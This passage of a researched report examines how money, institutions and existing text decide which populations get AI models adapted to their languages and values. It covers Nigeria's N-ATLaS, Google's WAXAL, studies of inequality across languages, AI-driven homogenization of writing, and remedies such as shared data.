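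Many of the examples came from public collections that Awarri translated with Google Translate and OpenAI's models. Others were machine-written from Nigerian sources such as the newspaper *Punch* and the BBC's Pidgin service, and people checked and corrected the translations. Translation can make a model more fluent, but an answer that tells an American to set boundaries with his mother still gives that advice in Yoruba. Example answers strongly influence a model's values, so N-ATLaS may have learned to give foreign advice in Nigerian languages, in addition to whatever it inherited from Llama.

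Human evaluators gave the model 4.21 out of 5 in English, 3.98 in Hausa, 3.87 in Igbo and 2.69 in Yoruba. They made only 140 evaluations in Hausa, and some of the scores are puzzling, with the model getting a perfect 5 for usefulness in Hausa but 1.11 for bias and fairness. Awarri lists bias as a known problem but doesn't say what kind the evaluators found. It plans to train the model on human feedback later, when it could ask Nigerians which advice they prefer.

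Nigeria's national model also inherited Llama 3's tokenizer. Somide ranked Llama 3.1's similar tokenizer tenth of 11 for African languages, so the Nigerian model probably needs more tokens for a Yoruba sentence than GPT-5 does. It can still be cheaper to run because it is so small. It doesn't support Pidgin, even though its training data included Pidgin texts and many Nigerians from different ethnic groups use Pidgin to talk to one another.

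### Google, Masakhane and foundations

In 2021, Google began collecting WAXAL, a set of speech recordings in 27 African languages with over 100 million speakers (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, *WAXAL*, 2026). For 19 of the languages, more than 5,000 people described pictures in their own words, and paid local experts transcribed about 2,340 hours of the recordings. Another 11,760 hours have no transcript. For 15 languages or dialects, speakers read scripts aloud in a studio, producing about 247 hours of speech that developers can use to build synthetic voices.

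Google's WAXAL dataset has only studio recordings for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Swahili. These help a machine speak Hausa but do little to help it understand a caller, so Awarri's speech-recognition models fill a need that Google's data doesn't. For the languages with transcribed speech, training on WAXAL cut the average word error rate of a small Gemma model from 98% to 43%. A helpline with that error rate would still be of little use to a patient describing her symptoms.

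Picture descriptions contain few opinions about marriage or authority, so WAXAL can't do much to change a model's values.

African researchers have organized much of the other work themselves. Masakhane, a network that began with volunteers, has produced translated news and texts in which speakers have labeled names and parts of speech. *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026) adds text and speech in East African languages, which it describes as poorly covered by WAXAL. A Gates Foundation employee helped write the WAXAL paper, and Lundin works at the foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. A foundation can pay for work on Wolof without expecting Wolof speakers to buy anything, which makes it a source of S in the cost model. It also chooses the languages and subjects, and health and farming are more obvious priorities for a development charity than whose views on marriage a chatbot reflects.

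### Who owns the recordings and who profits

*WAXAL* (Siyavora and Diack, 2026) reports that the African universities and companies that collected the recordings keep ownership of them but have agreed to release them under CC-BY-4.0, a license that lets anyone use the data, even for profit, if they credit the source. So Makerere University in Uganda owns the recordings it collected but can't charge OpenAI for using them or revoke the license for anyone who already has a copy.

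Google and a startup in Kampala can both use open data for free, but Google can afford the chips to train a large model on it and the startup may not be able to. Critics of such projects worry that communities supply their voices and then pay foreign companies for products built from them. In WAXAL's favor, the local partners led the collection, and some built recording studios with project money. The recordings have already supported African research, including a collection of speech by Akan speakers with conditions such as cerebral palsy. Much of this might not exist without Google's money.

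Nigeria chose a more restrictive license for N-ATLaS. Anyone may use and adapt the model for free with up to 1,000 active users a month. Above that limit, the official terms require organizations and projects of every kind to get a separate license, and TechCabal also reports this requirement for commercial services. Adapted versions must keep the same terms, and renamed ones must carry the words "Powered by Awarri".

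The license stops a foreign company from building a large business on the model without paying. It also stops a Nigerian clinic network with more than 1,000 patients from using the model until Awarri and the ministry agree. It moves the possible profit from California to Lagos, which may be fairer to Nigeria as a country. But it has no provision for sharing fees with the people who recorded their voices, such as Hausa speakers who read sentences into their phones, so it may be no fairer to them.

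Iceland also gave its data away, and few Icelanders have reason to regret it, because OpenAI used the data to improve a product they could afford. A Yoruba speaker who contributes recordings benefits similarly only if someone then builds a good Yoruba product that she can afford.

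## What decides the order across the cases

Money explains much of the order in which populations got an adapted model. It came from customers in some countries and from governments in others, and most of it paid for fluency, cultural knowledge or general ability. The closest matches between the models and people's everyday values mostly came about without anyone paying for them.

| Population | Potential users | Revenue per user | Existing text and data | Outside money | Who chose the values | What people got |
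|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | high | very large | little needed | companies, partly through their choice of text and raters | fluency, cultural knowledge, a fairly close match in values |
| China | 1.4 billion | medium | large | private investors | the state on politics, nobody in particular on private life | fluency, cultural knowledge, official political positions |
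| India | 1.4 billion | very low | uneven across languages | subsidized chips for Sarvam | mostly global companies | work on fluency and cultural knowledge in the largest languages |
| Iceland | 0.4 million | high | small but well organized | public language program | OpenAI, with 40 volunteers | better fluency, some cultural knowledge |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | high | small | €4 million in the first year, half of it public | educational psychologists, on teaching only | a tutor that asks questions in Estonian |
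| United Arab Emirates | 11 million | high | large for Arabic, smaller for the dialect | investment in OpenAI and its data centers | reportedly the government | government pilots, no national version announced |
| South Korea | 52 million | high | large | chips worth 120 billion won in the current stage | the competing companies | ability and fluency, values untested |
| Southeast Asia (SEA-LION) | 690 million | mixed | medium to very small | Singapore's S$70 million program | mostly the developers of the base models | better fluency and cultural knowledge |
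| Nigeria | over 220 million | very low | very small in local languages | some state support, Google, foundations | mostly Meta, through Llama | a small model that is weak in Yoruba |

The revenue column is rough. App sales support the entries for the United States and India, and the others follow national income.

### What the cost model explains

The cost model accounts for most of the effort in the table. American customers bring in enough money to justify almost any adaptation. Each user in India brings in little money, but the number of users and their expected growth made work like IndQA worthwhile. Iceland and Estonia have few users, but their governments made up for the small markets. Nigeria has more than 500 times as many people as Iceland, but it lacks both India's commercial promise and Iceland's years of public spending on language data.

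Dates are a poor guide to which populations got value-aligned AI first. Nigeria released its national model two months before OpenAI announced IndQA, but that model is small and was trained largely on translated examples, so it doesn't put Yoruba speakers ahead of Hindi speakers.

The audit of personal dilemmas offers a hint that attention from companies may also affect values. Nigerians and Indians gave similarly collectivist answers to the World Values Survey, scoring 1.94 and 2.08 in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, where a higher score means more individualist. Adding the models' average error to each gives the score of the advice itself:

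Nigeria: 1.94 + 1.85 = 3.79

India: 2.08 + 0.82 = 2.90

The models adjusted their advice much further for Indians than for Nigerians, although the two populations started in nearly the same place. India's larger supply of text and greater commercial importance could be the reason. But this compares just two countries, from an audit that covered only ten.

### What the cost model gets wrong

Germany doesn't fit the cost model. It is a rich market, and German is one of the most common languages on the web, yet the advice for Germans was 0.68 points too individualist, not much better than the result for India. Scandinavians got some of the closest matches in the European comparison, though there is no sign that anyone paid to align the models with their values. The cost model predicts where companies and governments will make an effort, but a population can also get a good match because its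 values happen to be close to the defaults.

South Korea is a different kind of exception. With the invented figures from the cost model ($20 a year per user, 2% of it at risk and a fixed cost of $3 million), 30 million Korean users would put $12 million a year at risk, four times the fixed cost. A foreign company would have reason to adapt its model without a subsidy. The South Korean government spends public money anyway, for control, skills and security of supply, none of which the cost model includes.

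In China, legal pressure raised d for political answers but not for advice about private life. Governments elsewhere also react more strongly to political answers than to private advice. The Dokdo answer led to a national program in South Korea, while no government in these cases has started one in response to a chatbot's foreign advice about marriage.

The cost model needs a separate fixed cost and a separate d for each thing a company might improve. Bad grammar drives users away quickly and is easy to detect. Not knowing about a festival is embarrassing, and a local expert can write a question to test for it. Advice that conflicts with local values is harder to measure, and users may not recognize it as a fault in the product.

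### Six thousand languages

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of wealth, population and government support, especially since they were not a random sample. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues looked for a pattern across 6,003 languages. They used archived copies, from 2020 to 2025, of Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets, to count the models available for each language.

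Languages with more speakers tend to have more models, but the link is weak. For the 1,732 languages with at least one model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two numbers:

log(models) = constant + 0.312 × log(speakers)

With a slope of 0.312, the line predicts that a language with ten times as many speakers as another will have 10^0.312, or about 2.05, times as many models. A language would need about 1,600 times as many speakers to have ten times as many models. Speaker numbers account for about 30% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of models (R² = 0.304). Removing the 20 most widely spoken languages, including English and Mandarin, lowered the slope only to 0.285, so the result doesn't depend on them.

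The line leaves out every language without a model, so it doesn't show how a language gets its first one. Adding those languages would probably make the slope steeper, since many of them have very few speakers.

Occhini and colleagues also ranked the languages by their number of models and found a break near rank 116. On each side of it, the number of models at rank k follows a power law:

models(k) = C / k^α

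The exponent α is 0.89 above the break and 1.69 below it. By these estimates, the language ranked 100th has a little over half as many models as the one ranked 50th, while the language ranked 400th has less than a third as many as the one ranked 200th.

Almost all the languages above the break are official languages of a state or an international body. Schools, publishers and government offices use them every day, which isn't true of most languages below the break. The researchers interpret the break as the line between languages with and without institutional support. It falls at Maithili, one of the official Indian languages that OpenAI and Anthropic both left out. But institutional support varies in degree, and a language with official status may still have few books or schools.

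### Breton, Finnish and Latin

The languages that don't fit the trend are more informative than the trend itself. Breton, a regional language of France with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers. On speaker numbers alone, Igbo should have almost five times as many. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers but only ten models, and Chittagonian, spoken by about 13 million people in Bangladesh, has one.

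Finland's languages do unusually well, including North Saami, Inari Saami and South Saami, which very few people speak. Occhini and colleagues credit the European Union's support for minority languages. The case resembles Iceland's, but on a larger scale.

Latin also has more models than the line predicts, although it has no native speakers to sell to. Universities teach it, scholars care about it, and its texts are free of copyright. Enthusiasts can have a similar effect. In 2013, Microsoft offered machine translation for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, when Igbo and Somali had none.

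Rich countries don't necessarily have AI models for all their languages. Developers have made at least one model for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia. American money has gone overwhelmingly into English, and American speakers of Indigenous languages have gained little from living in the same country as the world's leading AI companies.

Existing text matters too. In one of the researchers' statistical models, whether a language had a Bible translation was the strongest predictor of how many AI models it had, ahead of the number of speakers. Missionaries translated the Bible into many languages whose speakers had little money, and developers can now use those translations as training data. The translation work covered part of F in the cost model long before AI companies existed.

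### Growing concentration

The gap between languages in the number of models has widened since 2020. English gained up to 50,000 models in one year, while languages at the bottom of the ranking, such as Kwangali in Namibia and Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained about four a year on average. English now has roughly ten times as many models as the general pattern predicts.

Many of the models listed for small languages are multilingual systems that claim to cover dozens or hundreds of languages, so Occhini and colleagues repeated the count with only single-language models. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language has an equal share and close to 1 if one language has nearly everything, rose from 0.910 to 0.966. Developers who work on just one language are even more likely to choose English or another large one.

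These numbers probably overstate how fast the gap in useful technology is growing. The researchers point out that English already has so many capable models that another adds little. A first working model for Kwangali could matter more to its speakers than thousands of new English models would to English speakers.

### Wealth or numbers

In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) counted how many research papers on language technology mentioned each language. They then tested whether the number of people who use a language or those people's combined economic output better predicted the count.

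A language's economic output is estimated as a share of national GDP equal to its speakers' share of the population. Nahuatl has 1.7 million speakers, about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so its estimated output is 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. This assumes that Nahuatl speakers are as rich as other Mexicans, which probably overstates their economic power.

Economic output was a better predictor than the number of users. The researchers scored each statistical model on how well it predicted languages left out of the fit. The model that used only the number of users scored about 70 points below the one that used only GDP, while a model that used neither scored 437 points below the GDP model. The number of users alone therefore provides most of the same information. The two measures are so closely correlated that the researchers can't attribute the result to wealth alone.

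Wealth predicts the order less well within a language than between languages. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) tested machine translation on 30 dialects of seven languages. The quality of translation into English had a correlation of 0.69 with how similar a dialect's vocabulary was to that of a well-served dialect, but only 0.16 with GDP and −0.13 with population. A poor community can therefore get decent translation if its speech resembles that of a richer one. But this gives the community no influence over the model's values, because all the data came from the richer one.

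The wider studies support the view that money, institutions and existing text direct effort towards some languages. They are much weaker evidence of how well people are served, because a model on Hugging Face may be nearly useless and the site may not include some good ones. Iceland's biggest gain, for example, came through GPT-4, which OpenAI doesn't publish there. Occhini and colleagues tried to address quality by checking which languages had published tests, and found a similar concentration, but a test shows only that someone can measure a model's performance.

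These counts don't measure values, and a language spoken in several countries has no single set of values to match. The correlations also don't show which factor came first. A wealthy population can pay for schools and newspapers, which produce text that attracts developers, but a government can start the same process by supporting a language for political reasons. Useful technology may then encourage people to write more in that language.

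### Whether people pay for shared values

Direct evidence that users reward companies for sharing their values is thin, and most of it concerns politics in Britain and the United States.

People prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in Britain spent up to five minutes discussing a topic, such as higher taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5 that argued for one side. Participants trusted the model more and found it more competent when it shared their opinion. But the effect on satisfaction was small. The correlations of 0.22 and 0.14 imply that a participant's own opinion accounted for only about 2% to 5% of the variation. The study also did not test whether people would pay for the chatbot or keep using it.

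When people can choose, many choose AI that matches their politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, offered Americans two free, equally convenient fact-checking chatbots and showed them examples of the news outlets each would use. Among liberals, 88.8% picked the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. People didn't sort completely by politics, since more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, which relied on outlets such as *The Guardian*.

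A similar split appears on the social network X. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) analyzed almost 1.7 million requests for fact-checks. Users who asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. In a separate experiment, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them. Some users may therefore be choosing a chatbot for its brand or owner more than for the values in its answers.

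The clearest case of people changing how they spend is a boycott. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to work with the US Department of War and Anthropic refused. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28% one day and 25% the next, about 60% in total.

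But ChatGPT's daily American users were down only 2% from the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. ChatGPT's share of the app market had also been falling before the boycott, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later (Fortune, 2026). By April, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all growing, according to the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026).

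The boycotters were also reacting to the companies, not to their models' advice. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that some cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Donald Trump. A slight bias in advice about elderly parents usually doesn't get the news coverage that a military contract does.

Other evidence suggests that users care more about ability. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people consult chatbots about decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. Some people got a version instructed to agree with them more. After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, and the researchers carried out some of those choices. Extra agreement lowered the share who wanted it again by 1.5 percentage points, which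 could be due to chance. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the share by 5.6 points. However, even the ordinary version was quite agreeable, and backing someone's first idea about an investment is different from sharing their views on family.

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) gave Japanese and American participants drafts in different styles. Japanese participants kept slightly more of a draft in the indirect style common in Japan than of a more direct one, with scores of 0.904 and 0.869. Americans showed no significant preference. The Japanese participants evidently noticed the cultural mismatch, but they still kept most of the more direct text. The experiment tested manners in business email, which people may care about less than religion or marriage.

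Surveys show similar priorities among users. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, far more than asked for anything else. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that Germans and Americans want different kinds of moderation, but warns against relying only on what people say they prefer.

If d is close to zero for everyday morality, richer Nigerian customers would give OpenAI a reason to improve its Yoruba, but not necessarily its advice about a cousin's school fees. This would explain why the companies in the table so often stop at fluency and cultural knowledge. Governments and foundations would then have to pay for work on values, or regulators would have to require it.

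The evidence of demand may also be weak because the leading American and Chinese models have similar leanings on private morality, so a dissatisfied user in Kano or Hanoi may have nothing better to switch to. Businesses could care more than individuals, since a bank doesn't want its helpline to offend customers, but none of these studies tested business buyers. An AI company could measure demand by giving two random groups of users in Lagos the same model with different default values, then counting how many in each group still paid for it six months later. If the numbers were the same, the company would have little commercial reason to pay for a closer match to users' values.

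## Whether the inequality lasts

An inequality between populations is durable, rather than just a delay, if it remains after models work as well in the disadvantaged population's language as in others and have become cheaper to adapt.

A lower cost of alignment ends the inequality only if someone has a reason to adapt the AI, as the cost model's invented figures illustrate. Suppose the fixed cost of alignment falls from $3 million to $300,000. If advice that sounds foreign still puts 2% of the company's margin at risk, alignment is worth $4 million, $1 million and $400,000 for the three populations in that example, and all of them get it without outside money. If such advice puts only 0.1% at risk, alignment is worth $200,000, $50,000 and $20,000, and none of them gets it.

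Gaps in performance and gaps in default values may not last equally long. Users notice bad grammar, and performance has improved quickly in several of the cases. GPT-4's Icelandic, for instance, improved with far fewer examples than had been tried on GPT-3 without success. The likely reason is transfer, in which a model applies what it learned from large languages to a small one. The performance gap looks temporary for languages with a moderate amount of text, but it could last much longer for Wolof or Khmer, especially as developers keep adding models for English far faster than for small languages.

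Transfer between languages helps less with value alignment and may even hurt it. If a model answers in Yoruba using what it learned in English, its advice may also come from the English text.

### Writing with a foreign assistant

The gap in values could also close because people become more like the model. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 Indians and 58 Americans who each wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 65 randomly chosen participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept or ignore. The most common suggestions for food and festivals included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

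Indian and American texts on the same topic were more similar in meaning when the writers used the suggestions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.48 without them. With suggestions, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to that of unaided Americans, and Americans' writing moved 0.12 standard deviations closer to that of unaided Indians.

A simple program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 36 of the 65 assisted writers were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Grammatical errors fell by about the same amount in both groups, so corrected grammar doesn't explain the change. The content also changed. Writing about Diwali, one unaided participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi,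 while one with suggestions described lights, sweets and family gatherings.

The study was small, with only 24 Indians writing unaided. Its similarity test treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent observations, although they came from 118 people, so the result looks more certain than it is.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for 149 people and again found that Indians relied on the suggestions more. GPT-4o supplied an average of 44% of the Indians' text and 18% of the Americans'. But every participant had suggestions, so this experiment can't confirm that the suggestions make Indian writing more American.

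*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* shows that AI drafts can move Japanese workers toward a more direct style and American workers toward a less direct one. In the experiment, 175 people wrote to a supervisor in their own language, once alone, once with a direct draft and once with an indirect one. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and similar phrases. With the direct draft, Japanese emails had 3.7 fewer of these per 100 words than those written alone. With the indirect draft, American emails had 4.9 more. A draft in the style of the writer's own culture changed the count by about half a phrase or less.

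Participants kept most of each draft, so their emails largely took on its style. The researchers had also chosen the drafts with the strongest contrast. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary use, because GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English. Current models already adapt somewhat to the user's language, at least in manners.

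The experiment covered a single session and didn't test whether people write differently afterwards. Studies of values differ on how long a chatbot's influence lasts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a short exchange can have a lasting effect, while *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports only a temporary shift toward more personal priorities.

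### Looking for convergence online

If AI were making people's writing more alike on a large scale, the effect should appear on public websites, but the evidence there is weak. In an earlier study, Liu found that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum seemed to grow more similar after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that this result came mostly from the length of the comments.

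Cutting the same comments to different lengths gave an average similarity of 0.904 at ten words and 0.968 at 150, a difference eight times as large as the reported rise. Replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length removed any real change in what people were saying, but still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. Answers on Stack Exchange's technical question-and-answer sites also seemed to converge after ChatGPT's release, but only because they had become longer.

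The evidence from randomized experiments is stronger. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who saw an AI-generated idea produced more similar stories. Liu and Shu reanalyzed the experiment and found the same effect with all three language models they used to measure similarity. Differences in length are also unlikely to explain the Indian and American results, because the texts in all four groups were about equally long. AI assistance can therefore make people's writing more alike while they use it, but these website data don't show that it has done so across whole communities.

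### How a lead could sustain itself

Companies learn from the people who already use their products, which favors populations that adopted them early. But having more users doesn't guarantee a better match. In Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha's experiment, Indians accepted 25% of AI suggestions and Americans accepted 19%. Yet Indians changed at least one suggestion in slightly more of their tasks and gained less speed from each one they accepted. A company that treated acceptance as approval would conclude that Indians were more satisfied.

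The email experiment has a similar problem. Nearly 97% of Japanese participants asked for both drafts, compared with 64% of Americans. The company would see little sign in usage records alone that one draft's style was foreign to the Japanese participants.

Text written by earlier models can also preserve a lead. Some of it reaches the web, where developers collect it for pretraining, and some they use directly in post-training, as with SEA-LION and Nigeria's national model. Training on model-written examples is one of the main ways to make adaptation cheaper, but it can also pass on the defaults of the model that wrote them.

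Institutions may also come to depend on one model. Estonia has built teaching criteria, privacy agreements and a randomized trial around an app that runs on ChatGPT, and moving to another model would mean repeating some of that work. But AI Singapore has changed base models several times, so dependence on one developer isn't inevitable. The similar defaults of the leading models are a bigger obstacle for an institution that wants to switch to a model with different values.

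### Telling a model which country the user is from

The cheapest remedy is to name the user's country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested this on 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country. The researchers asked each question in the local language, and then again with one of three additions. One said that the user was from the country, one told the model to answer as if it were from there, and one asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. They measured the distance between the model's answer and the answers of real people, on a scale from 0 to 1:

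improvement = distance for the plain English question − distance with the new prompt

A negative number means that the prompt moved the model further away.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from …" | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
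| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4 started at a distance of about 0.34. Stating the user's country reduced that distance by roughly 2%, and asking for a prediction reduced it by 21%. The distance can't fall to zero because the model picks one answer to questions that people disagree about.

A model asked for its own view may be right not to change its opinion much when the user says "I am from Egypt." But a woman who wants advice about her marriage is much more likely to mention where she lives than to ask the model to predict the average Egyptian's opinion. GPT-5.4 evidently has more information about Egyptian values than it uses when someone says they are Egyptian.

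If a model lacked knowledge of a population's values, that population would have to wait for more data. But if the model has the knowledge and doesn't use it by default, the developer could narrow part of the gap at little cost, and any gap that persists is due more to incentives or policy.

Asking models to predict people's answers helped most on questions about religion and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, whose answers are far from the models' defaults. It helped less on questions about trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in India and underestimated it in China. Three models made for particular languages did no better. On Hindi questions about India, the local model Airavata improved by 0.031 when asked to predict, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4 and 0.108 for Gemini.

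### Values change, and models lag behind

Naming the country works much better when the task is to describe a whole population. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer the ten questions behind the cultural map that Tao and colleagues had used. With no country named, the models' estimates were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest position on the map. Naming the country cut this distance to 0.15 to 0.24 units, a reduction of more than 60% for every model. For scale, the average country is 0.40 units from the center of the map.

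The remaining errors don't simply follow the amount of text available. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries the models placed least accurately, though most of these have plenty of text online. Iran had the smallest error.

The models' estimates were also out of date. Daryani and colleagues compared each model's estimate for a country with that country's past surveys to find the closest match. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the closest match was on average 4.5 years older than the latest survey. For Claude Opus 4.8 it was 7 years older, and Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5 fell in between. Telling the models the year of the latest survey made almost no difference. These lags are probably too high, because the method can match an estimate to the latest survey or an earlier one but not to a later date, so random errors also count as lag. On the other hand, the lags don't include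 the age of the latest surveys, which are several years old.

The models also underestimated change. For ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced 45% to 68% of the movement. Six countries, including India, Japan and Indonesia, had reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 attempts.

When a population's values change, a model that once matched them can stop doing so, even if nobody alters the model. Restoring the match takes new surveys and tests, and a company is more likely to pay for these in a profitable market. The fixed cost of alignment therefore recurs, which gives rich populations a lasting advantage even if each round is cheap.

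Rising incomes would help poorer populations pay for that work. If the margin on each of the 100 million users in the cost model rose from $0.50 to $2, the increase would justify spending the original $3 million, provided that 2% of the margin was still at risk. Modernization has also tended to move societies toward secular and self-expression values, which are the models' defaults. But Daryani and colleagues cite research showing that values around the world have, on the whole, grown further apart over the past four decades, so economic growth alone may not bring Nigeria's values closer to those defaults.

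### Cheap training and the majority's answer

Open weights let a university or ministry adapt a model itself, so adaptation no longer depends on whether the original developer expects to profit. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers trained six small open models on survey answers from just 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then had the models answer other questions in the role of particular people, such as a female teacher in China, and compared the answers with those of real respondents.

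Training raised the alignment scores by about 2 to 12 points out of 100, but it also made the models' answers much more uniform across countries. On a scale where 0 means people from different countries all give the same answer, real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. One version of Gemma fell to 0.5, so it gave nearly the same answers whichever country its character came from.

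The way researchers score alignment can encourage this. Take the community where 70% would tell a son to take over his parents' shop and 30% would tell him to leave. If a model always recommends the shop, it agrees with a randomly chosen member 70% of the time. If it gives the two answers in their true proportions, the rate is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The model that reflects the community's disagreement gets the lower score, even though it would be better aligned under Yao and colleagues' definition, which compares whole distributions.

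Training made the match worse for one Nigerian character in every model family, and in the Qwen models the score fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Cheap training could therefore reduce inequality between countries while increasing it within them, because the majority would get a model that matches its values and everyone else would get one that matches theirs less well than before.

That outcome isn't certain, because the experiment used small models, multiple-choice questions and only one kind of training, imitation of example answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models can produce a much wider range of replies when asked, so a developer who collected and rewarded varied answers might avoid some of the flattening.

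### Whether a shared default is a harm

A common default may protect minorities from the majority around them. The models in Haslett and colleagues' comparison were more accepting of homosexuality than Chinese respondents were. A gay student in Henan may get kinder advice from a model with American leanings than from one that matches his neighbors. On this view, matching models more closely to national opinion could hurt those with the least power.

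This is a strong argument against copying a national majority, but a weaker one for a single set of values. The defaults don't favor minorities in general. In Wightman and colleagues' European study, the models agreed less with Muslims than with any other social group. A model can also refuse to help anyone persecute the student and still offer the grieving woman the comfort of her faith. Nobody's rights are at stake if a Nigerian pays her cousin's school fees before adding to her own savings, so there is little to gain from steering her toward the American answer.

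The difficult cases are those where people disagree about whether something is a right or a custom, such as a parent's say in a daughter's marriage. Someone has to decide these cases, and for most of the world a few companies now do.

People may accept a model's suggestion simply because it is quick, which complicates the argument that cultures have always borrowed from one another and that users are free to ignore a suggestion. Gao and colleagues showed some participants a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions about values before they started writing. In this group, 24% of the text came from the model, compared with 36% among people who saw no chart. Some of the borrowing was apparently not a considered choice, although the chart may also have hinted that the researchers wanted original writing. Two other versions of the chart, which participants saw after answering questions about their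 own values, had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

Waiting can also help populations that get an adapted model late, because they can avoid the mistakes of earlier projects. For example, a later project could choose a better tokenizer than the one in Nigeria's national model and learn from Estonian students' lukewarm response to their app.

However, late adopters benefit only from tests that cover their own problems. Years of use by Americans will expose errors in code and arithmetic that would also affect a farmer in Kano. They won't show whether a model misreads his Hausa question about pesticide, or whether his family would find its advice selfish. Late adopters therefore gain more in performance by waiting than they do in alignment with their values.

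Individual settings might make national defaults matter less. In Europe, more than half of the variation in people's agreement with the models was among people with the same country and social profile, so a model that adapted to each person could do better than any national version. It could serve both the religious minority and the majority in a secular country, and no one would have to choose a single set of values to represent the nation.

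So far, the simplest form of this works poorly, since telling the model "I am from …" has only a small effect. A detailed profile might do better, but the people whose values differ most from the model's defaults would have to explain the most. If the model guessed their values from their language or location instead, it might stereotype them. Many writing tools also offer suggestions inside an email program or browser, where users can't give the model instructions.

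Settings also don't help people when someone else controls the AI that affects them. The Indian shopkeeper in Abu Dhabi can tell his own chatbot what he believes, but he can't adjust the AI that checks his import papers.

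## What governments, funders and AI companies can change

Governments, foundations and companies can lower the fixed cost of alignment (F in the cost model), add outside money (S), or raise the share of its margin that a company loses when its model's values suit people badly (d). Nobody can quickly change how many people speak Yoruba (N) or how much a company earns from each of them (m). Lowering F is enough for populations whose market almost justifies the work. Where d is close to zero, someone also has to supply S or raise d.

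### Shared data

Language and preference data are expensive to gather but almost free to copy. *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World’s Languages*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, calls such data nonrival because two organizations can use it at once without either losing anything. But a company that gathers Kinyarwanda recordings and publishes them also helps its competitors, so each company would rather wait for another to pay. A government or foundation has no competitors to worry about and can pay once for everyone. Free data lowers F but doesn't eliminate it, because each company still has to pay for its own training and tests.

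Iceland is the best evidence that sharing works. OpenAI used the country's freely shared text in several models, though it mainly improved fluency. Private collections help fewer people. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, adapted a model using more than a million questions and answers about pregnancy and newborns. According to the Center for Global Development, organizations often can't reuse data like this even when the owner shares it, because nobody has checked it thoroughly enough.

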